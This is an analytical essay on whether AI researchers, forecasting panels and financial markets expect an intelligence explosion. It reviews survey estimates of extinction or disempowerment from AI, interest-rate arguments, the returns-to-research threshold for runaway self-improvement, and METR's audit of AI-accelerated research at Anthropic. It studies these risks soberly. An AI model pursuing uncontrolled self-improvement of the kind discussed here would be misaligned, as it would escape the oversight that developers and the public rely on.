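Surveys usually ask whether the effects of advanced AI will be good or bad, which is only a rough guide to their size. The extreme answers are the most useful, since an extremely good or bad result for humanity implies a very large change. Müller and Bostrom asked people to divide 100 percent among five possible outcomes. On average, respondents gave 42 percent to the two extremes: 24 percent to "extremely good" and 18 percent to "extremely bad", which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe.

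Attendees of the AGI conferences gave the two extremes a combined probability of 52 percent, and even the more cautious group, the most-cited researchers, gave a 28 percent chance that AI would change humanity's situation enormously. But the questionnaire set no deadline and did not define "extremely good," so a respondent might have meant a cure for cancer or the end of all scarcity.

Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was 18 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures. About a quarter put the chance at 25 percent or more.

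Question wording affects answers about extinction less than it affects predicted dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, explains that four differently worded questions about extinction produced similar answers. But when a separate study described by Portfolio asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their own concerns, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. The two findings are compatible, since a person can give a catastrophe a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

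None of these figures is the probability of a singularity, because a singularity could turn out well or badly, and AI could cause a catastrophe without one. But if the AI researchers meant the numbers they gave, they don't generally expect AI to be a useful but ordinary technology.

### Forecasting panels

AI researchers know their field but may have little practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address this by surveying the same people repeatedly and comparing them with superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in scored tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's main project, LEAP, which sends monthly surveys to computer scientists, economists and other experts and also questions members of the public.

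The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May of that year. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

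The dates leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so their even-chance date must be later. The panel is therefore more cautious than the respondents to AI Impacts, who gave 2042 for machines that could also do physical tasks. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the institute asks about every occupation and AI Impacts gets much later dates when it does the same.

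Experts on the panel disagree nearly as much as the wider field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives an example from 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at about 81 percent or more, and another quarter at about 30 percent or less. When forecasts are spread this widely, the median matches few experts' views.

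Most of LEAP's questions concern less dramatic changes. According to Portfolio, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the questions. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

The institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and first reported that experts gave the "rapid" progress scenario a 23 percent chance. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched what had happened. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, as a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

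The share of panelists an expert expects to judge progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she is certain that AI will progress at a moderate pace, but expects 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid. She answers 23 percent, although she gives rapid progress no chance at all. Another expert gives the same answer because she sees a 23 percent chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone agrees, and expects nobody to call it rapid otherwise. Asking about the panel's future judgement lets the institute score forecasts on questions that have no objective answer, but the average answer doesn't reveal which of the two experts is typical.

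Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and forecast, has much earlier dates. In July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, with about 1,900. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test and do well at a school mathematics exam, a language test and an old video game. The criteria for general AI include a longer and more adversarial Turing test and the ability to assemble a model car.

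Neither set of requirements includes doing research or outperforming professionals in every occupation. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute forecasts are therefore nearly two decades apart partly because they forecast different things. The forecasters also differ, since the institute recruits its panel and Metaculus forecasters choose the questions that interest them.

### Who answers, and when

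The effect of self-selection is unusually clear in a survey at Harvard University in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports responses from the audience at a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. Before the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was around 50 percent. When AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers nearly the same question in 2023, the median was 5 percent.

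The talk explains little of the difference between the audience and the researchers. It raised the audience's median estimate to around 70 percent, but the audience's mean was already 50.5 percent before the talk and rose only to 56.9 percent, while the researchers' mean was 16.2 percent. Studying the subject doesn't explain the audience's worry either, since attendees who had read little about it began with estimates as high as those of attendees who knew it well.

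Kestin and Soares list other reasons for the gap. They asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and to choose from ranges of probability, whereas AI Impacts had let people write any number. AI had also improved a good deal in the meantime, and the researchers' own median had doubled by the end of 2024. A comparison with identical wording still shows a large difference. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Few of the people at the talk were undergraduates, so this doesn't isolate the effect of self-selection either, but it does suggest that the audience was a poor guide to opinion at the university.

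Who responds also affects the results of expert surveys, though less visibly. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65 percent of the people they contacted from AGI conferences they had hosted or organised, but from only 29 percent of the most-cited researchers and 10 percent of a Greek AI association. The conference-goers therefore supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) across all respondents was 2040, the same as the conference-goers' median, while the other three groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050. The conference-goers also differed on how HLMI might be reached, as 46 percent of them thought that copying a whole brain in software would contribute, compared with none of the most-cited researchers.

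Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. They looked for researchers who had written about self-improvement or attended workshops on related subjects, and asked early participants to suggest others. They tried to include critics, but researchers who consider the subject silly are less likely to have published on it or to spend an hour discussing it. The finding that 20 of the 25 regard automated AI research as an urgent risk therefore can't be extended to AI researchers in general. The disagreement between company scientists and academics is more informative because both groups had agreed to the same interview.

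Video interviews with people from the leading AI companies, published by the non-profit Palisade Research, have an even more selective sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of the 12 people featured so far, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. The organisers acknowledge that they found participants through their own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

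AI Impacts has the best sample, but nine in ten of the people it invited to the latest survey did not reply. In 2023, most of the groups that the team could compare responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics such as where people work, but it doesn't show whether people who expect dramatic progress were more likely to respond. The survey may also understate expectations of an explosion. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Judging by the interviews, those researchers are the most likely to expect an explosion.

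They may also know something the others don't. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and only four expected companies to release it. To the extent that companies keep it to themselves, most of the researchers on the AI Impacts list will have to judge the chance of an intelligence explosion without seeing the systems that might cause one. Readers of METR's November 2026 report on the pace of research at Anthropic already face a similar problem. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which redacted the most important evidence before publication.

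The report persuaded some forecasters that an explosion was close, but Mother Jones notes that the most alarmed among them belong to a small community whose premises remain disputed. Even within that community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. The alarmed forecasters' warnings are further evidence of what their community believes, but can't be added to the surveys as independent opinions from across the field.

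They do show how much has happened since December 2024, when AI Impacts collected its latest answers. Researchers' opinions may have changed as well. In that survey, 34 percent said they would feel most optimistic if AI developed more slowly worldwide, and the same share preferred faster development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different people different questions, but if researchers have become that much more worried, their forecast dates and their opinion of the intelligence explosion argument have probably changed too.

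The definitions differ from row to row in the following table, so its dates do not form a single trend.

| Population | Question | When asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 AI experts and conference-goers (Müller and Bostrom) | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 | 2012–2013 | 10% and 75% (medians) |
| Published AI researchers (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*) | Is the intelligence explosion argument broadly correct? | 2016 | 29% likely, 21% about even, 50% unlikely |
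| The same survey | Dramatic increase in technological progress within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 | 2016 | 20% and 80% (medians) |
| 299 published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Is the intelligence explosion argument broadly correct? | October 2023 | 29% likely, 24% about even, 47% unlikely |
| 2,778 published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Even chance that machines can do all tasks, or all occupations | October 2023 | 2047, or 2116 |
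| 1,580 published AI researchers (Portfolio) | Even chance that machines can do all tasks, or all occupations | December 2024 | 2042, or 2098 |
| 25 researchers, interviewed (Field and colleagues) | Is automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks? | August–September 2025 | 20 of 25 named it |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk (Kestin and Soares) | Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | March 2026 | About 50% before the talk, about 70% after (medians) |
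| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus forecasters | Weakly general AI, and the first general AI system | July 2026 | August 2028, and October 2032 |
| 103 AI researchers, Cybernews survey (Playtech) | When will recursive self-improvement exist? | October 2026 | 26% already, 21% within two years, 3% never |

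## Whether investors and savers act as if they expected one

Market prices offer a second way to measure belief in a singularity. Unlike survey respondents, people who lend money for thirty years can lose a great deal if they misjudge the future. Prices also reflect the views of many people who are never surveyed. But prices depend on much besides beliefs about AI, so inferring those beliefs from prices requires a theory of how the two are related.

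### Why interest rates should rise

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, or dead. If many people save less, borrowers compete for a smaller supply of money, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. Expecting AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone should therefore raise rates, so we can use rates to test for these expectations without deciding which outcome is more likely.

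The standard formula is

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, ρ is impatience, and θ measures how much people dislike being poor in one year and rich in another. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. The risk of extinction raises ρ, because people care less about a future they may not live to see. An extra 5 percent chance of extinction each year would raise the real rate by about 5 percentage points.

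Past data give some support to the link between real yields and growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before faster growth. None of these countries grew at close to 30 percent a year, so applying the result to a singularity means extrapolating far beyond the data. The evidence on how the risk of extinction affects saving is more indirect. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

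### Real yields in late 2026

The US government sells bonds called TIPS whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure real interest rates fairly directly. The ten-year yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The thirty-year yield was 3.19 percent on 23 November, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. Someone who was sure of 30 percent growth and saved as the formula assumes would not lend at these rates.

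Few people are sure, though. Suppose that growth has some chance of jumping to 30 percent in three years' time and otherwise stays at 2 percent. It is tempting to average the two growth rates and put the result into the formula, but that overstates the effect. A hundred dollars means little to someone who has become a hundred times richer, so the price of a bond depends mostly on the futures in which nothing unusual happens. With the same values of ρ and θ as before, the yields work out as follows:

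| Chance that growth jumps to 30 percent in three years | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 22.6% | 28.2% |

If investors gave an explosion a 50 percent chance, the effect on yields would be obvious. A 10 percent chance would move yields no more than an ordinary change in central bank policy can, and the effect of a 1 percent chance would be too small to see. Chow and colleagues got similar results from a fuller model, in which a 10 percent chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive by 2043 added half a percentage point to the thirty-year rate, and a 45 percent chance added about three points.

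In their model, the thirty-year rate would also be 2.8 percent with no prospect of such AI, but the actual rate was 1.6 percent. The level of yields is therefore a poor guide, and changes may be more useful. The Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 1.843 percent in November 2025 (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). A year later the yield was 2.903 percent, the highest at such an auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). If AI were the only cause, the increase would correspond to about a 12 percent chance of an explosion in the example above.

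The rise in bond yields also has more ordinary explanations. US inflation was 3.8 percent in October 2026, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in real yields, which tighter monetary policy could raise as easily as hopes for AI could.

The causes of a rise in real yields are hard to separate. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63 percent on 6 November to 2.91 percent on 13 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Yields moved in the direction Chow and colleagues would predict, but investors were also preparing for the Federal Reserve's decision. Real yields have been much higher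 without any talk of an intelligence explosion, reaching 4.41 percent in January 2000.

Halperin himself claims only a limited use for the test. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said that even 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. He thinks the yields of March 2026, then the highest in 20 or 25 years, showed that investors were not confidently expecting 30 percent growth soon.

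Yields look low even for a much smaller boom. US productivity growth roughly doubled for about eight years from the mid-1990s. Klein (2026) concludes from that period in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that real rates in August 2026 were lower than a sustained productivity boom would make them. In a February 2026 poll cited in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60 percent of economists thought AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral real rate, the rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it.

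### How yields move when companies release new AI

If investors care about transformative AI, bond yields should change when investors learn something new about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for such changes. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each date to 30 days after, and used a regression to allow for releases that came close together. They then compared the results with those from 5,000 sets of random dates in the same years.

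Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also split the releases by whether Metaculus's predicted date for general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

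The evidence for the overall fall is moderately strong. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for having tested many bonds. Over the full 30 days on either side, the figure is about 13 percent. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three releases can make even the result for faster progress statistically insignificant, although its direction stays the same.

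Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it affects bonds with no direct connection to AI. But yields fell, whereas good news about AI should have raised them if Chow and colleagues are right. In a simple economic model, the fall means that each release lowered either expected consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large.

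The Marginal Revolution blog post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) took an earlier version of the study to mean that they do not. That follows only if the simple model is right, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several others. AI might enrich shareholders, who save much of what they gain, or lower the expected wages of bondholders. Faster growth might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, although the cost of insuring against a US default shows no strong pattern around the releases. The investment firm PIMCO finds some of this plausible, and its *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that AI may lower real rates for some years, even if it eventually raises growth.

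In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The four companies in Andrews and Farboodi's study mostly release closed models, so AI news as a whole may lower yields by less than their study suggests.

Investors who expected AI to shift income from wages to profits could trade the way Andrews and Farboodi describe without ever having considered a singularity. The study also weakens the argument from low interest rates, because if good news about AI lowers yields, low yields are not clear evidence that investors expect little from AI.

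### Whether low yields count against a singularity

People who expect a singularity have several possible explanations for why yields remain so low. One is that few investors share their view. Halperin says believers in San Francisco are redirecting tens of billions of dollars and their own careers because of this belief, but private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when he and his colleagues wrote their post. A singularity could still be coming if believers are too few to affect prices, but anyone who offers this explanation concedes that investors in general don't expect one.

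Chow and colleagues doubt that such a large mistake would last, because a few well-funded traders could profit from it. They estimate that if long-term rates ought to be three percentage points higher, people who bet against US government bonds could make at least $1 trillion in total. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said publicly that he made such a bet.

Such a bet can be hard to sustain. The trader borrows bonds and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A fund of long-dated TIPS loses about 20 percent of its price for every percentage point that real rates rise and gains about as much for every point they fall, so a trader who is right about the next decade could still run out of money in the first year. This risk is a good reason to think prices can stay wrong for a long time. It has mattered less since the end of 2022, because the thirty-year real rate has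 risen by about 1.6 points, enough to cut the price of such a fund by roughly 30 percent before interest and inflation payments. The bet would have gained from that fall whether or not AI contributed to it.

A winning bet would also be useless to a trader who was dead by the time it paid out, or so rich that money no longer mattered. This could deter someone who expects AI to take over before other investors notice. It does not explain why people keep lending. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of going extinct within a year and who can borrow $10 without interest. On average she expects to repay only $5, so she should want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100 percent. Lenders don't behave as if they shared her view. At the TIPS auction in November 2026, they bid for 2.43 times the $19 billion of bonds on offer, almost the same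 ratio as a year earlier.

Uncertainty better explains how low yields could coexist with high expectations. A safe bond pays out even if the hoped-for boom never comes, so cautious people will accept a low return on it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) includes a version of its model with a 4 percent chance each year of a boom that nearly doubles consumption. If people are not very cautious (a risk aversion of 1), the chance of a boom raises the safe interest rate by almost two percentage points. At a risk aversion of 3 it adds about half a point, and at 6 less than a tenth of a point. Investors could therefore believe a large boom has a real chance of happening without demanding high interest. But if they were nearly certain of it, they would have little reason to save in case it failed to arrive, and rates should still rise steeply.

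The formula also treats all growth as alike. Another post, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. If AI only produces more of what people already buy, extra money will matter less to them in the future. If it produces things that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that add decades to life, people might save more to afford them. Andrews and Farboodi note that models with a growing variety of goods can combine faster growth with flat or falling rates. Such rates could therefore be consistent with even a confident expectation of a singularity, provided that the new goods are valuable enough and cost money.

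### AI company shares and data centres

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. Expecting AI that stays under control should raise the value of the companies that build it, while expecting extinction should lower their value, so the two effects can cancel out. Even the expectation of controlled AI has an uncertain effect on share prices, because it would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today.

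*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests getting around this by comparing companies that AI would help with companies it would replace. Robeco describes how shares in property brokers, freight firms and data providers fell sharply in early 2026, as investors began to fear that AI would do these companies' work. But AI could put brokers out of business without setting off a singularity.

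Spending on data centres is stronger evidence of belief because the companies can't easily get the money back. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter give a forecast of $755 billion for 2026 and an estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4 percent of US output, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match the spending.

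They then calculate that a single boom making the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive would justify the investment. This boom would raise the sector's share of the economy from 3 to 8 percent and add about 5 percent to total output by 2030, or less than 1 percent a year. In the scenario they call a "singularity", two more booms follow, total output rises by 58 percent, and AI investment reaches about $3.2 trillion a year, more than four times the 2026 forecast. Even then, AI adds only about 8 percent a year to growth, far below the 30 percent that counts as explosive.

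The companies may privately hope for more, but they would not need to expect even that scenario to spend as much as they do now. Halperin thinks the next few years could resemble the late 1990s, with AI companies making a lot of money while economic growth stays well below 30 percent.

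## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Both believers in a singularity and sceptics expect AI to help people build better AI. They disagree about whether that help can keep growing faster than research gets harder. Economists who study innovation can compare the two rates with a single number.

### The threshold for a runaway

The returns to research, written r, are the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all research on the software so far. Efficiency is how much work the software does on a given set of chips, so a company that doubles the efficiency of its AI systems that do research can run twice as many of them on the same hardware.

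Suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. If A is efficiency and R is cumulative effort, A is proportional to R^r, and R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time A doubles. The threshold follows in three steps:

1. R grows by the same factor during every doubling of A, but starts from a higher level each time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
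2. The AI workforce does research twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last and growth is hyperbolic, with ε = 1 − 1/r in the equation for hyperbolic growth. If r is below 1, the doublings get longer. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months:

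| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to an 8-fold gain | Time to a gain of about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 25 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 18 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 16 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | 1.7 years |

An eightfold gain takes only nine months longer at r = 0.7 than at r = 1.2, so the two would be hard to tell apart early on, but a thousandfold gain takes over 23 years longer.

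There is good reason to expect r to fall as software improves, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation. Efficiency therefore has a limit, and r must approach zero near it. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling. It reaches 1 after four doublings, so progress stops accelerating after a 16-fold gain. That would be an explosion in the limited sense that Chan and colleagues use, but far less than the growth that Thorstad argues against.

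The calculation could also underestimate the feedback, because it counts better software only as more researchers. If the researchers also become smarter, the same chips will produce more good research than you would expect from the number of researchers alone.

### Estimates of r

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) estimated that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves about every 13 years. Their paper is the usual source for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Research productivity can fall steadily while r stays above 1, so this decline does not rule out an intelligence explosion, although it is often taken as evidence against one.

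In chipmaking, for example, the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to keep up Moore's law is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold. For the whole US economy, Bloom and his co-authors' figures imply an r of only about a third. Chip research did not set off runaway growth despite its high r, because denser chips did not do the research themselves.

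For AI, the relevant r is the one for software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has estimated r for several kinds of program, including around 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth (2025), in a paper for Forethought, reviewed such evidence and estimated r for AI software at about 1.2, though this is so uncertain that a value well below 1 remains plausible.

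These estimates depend heavily on how fast research effort has grown, which outsiders have to guess. If software efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year and research effort doubles 1.25 times a year, r is 1.2 and the forecast is acceleration. If effort instead doubles 1.7 times a year, r is just under 0.9 and the forecast is a slowdown. Estimates based on chess programs or image classifiers also may not apply to large language models, and all these estimates describe research done mostly by people.

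### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models, which takes computing power. The threshold calculation left this out by assuming that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, even if they share the same chips.

If researchers and chips contribute equally, doubling the researchers alone multiplies total research by only about 1.41 (the square root of 2). The threshold for r then rises from 1 to 2. In the past, companies' stocks of chips grew along with their staff, so an estimate of 1.2 may partly reflect progress due to the chips.

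How much the shortage of chips matters depends on whether researchers can make up for it. They might choose experiments more carefully, or learn from small models what will work in large ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if one input can easily replace the other. Suppose a company increases its researchers a hundredfold and keeps the same chips, and that the two inputs start out equally important:

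| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research |
|---|---|
| 2 (researchers can largely replace chips) | about 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 (researchers can do little without more chips) | just under 2-fold |

In the last row, even an unlimited number of researchers could not do more than double the research.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic specification gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would let software research far outpace the supply of chips. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the largest models, the same data gave an elasticity close to zero, which would stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

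Their study can't say which assumption is right, and outsiders mostly lack the figures that would decide it.

A company can also move chips from serving customers to research. Researchers described this trade-off in ten of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted. One thought $100,000 of computing power might produce research worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Moving chips would relieve a shortage only until research used all of them, and the company would give up revenue that could pay for more chips.

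### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, almost all evidence about the pace of research inside AI companies came from the companies themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside check so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of two or three full-time METR employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

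METR interviewed about 15 staff members. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it had access to data on unreleased models' benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of algorithms over time, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, the company's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a METR passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating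 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The result depends a good deal on the choice of method and data:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
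| Anthropic's technical card for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |

METR's main estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

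METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that including competitors' models distorts the comparison. The first explanation would be a serious problem for the main estimate, and the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

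METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which could produce a burst of progress without AI contributing to research. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose by 90 percent, AI would account for about 70 percentage points of that, a 1.7-fold speed-up. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

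METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, although they described "signs of life" suggesting that autonomous contributions might come soon. Field and colleagues' interviewees expected AI to take over parts of research and later to run the whole cycle. Anthropic seems to have reached only the first of these stages.

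METR also found no convincing evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or computing power for experiments would hold Anthropic back within 12 months. If METR is right, the compute limit will not stop the acceleration very soon. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and says it may have missed some. Twelve months is also too short to show whether chips would limit a much larger AI workforce.

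Bot Mutiny lists other gaps. METR didn't give separate speed-ups for each stage of training. It had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

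### How much the redactions matter

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other companies develop AI faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but thought that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap.

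This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be overrating the hidden evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another, according to NDTV.

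The redactions also hide the numbers most relevant to the threshold. METR saw historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and on its headcount. Someone with both could estimate r for a leading AI company from its own records, which is better than estimating it from chess programs. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates of algorithmic progress are among the results it could not describe publicly.

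METR has some reason to be careful about criticising Anthropic, because it depends on AI companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some by objecting to redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and might have welcomed a report of rapid progress or feared one that invited regulation. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is useful because he can see the redacted evidence, but he is not an independent source.

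### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole increase. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
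2. Researchers need computing power as well as time. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, which is 4-fold to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers need even more help to keep it up, so Cotra puts the figure at about tenfold.

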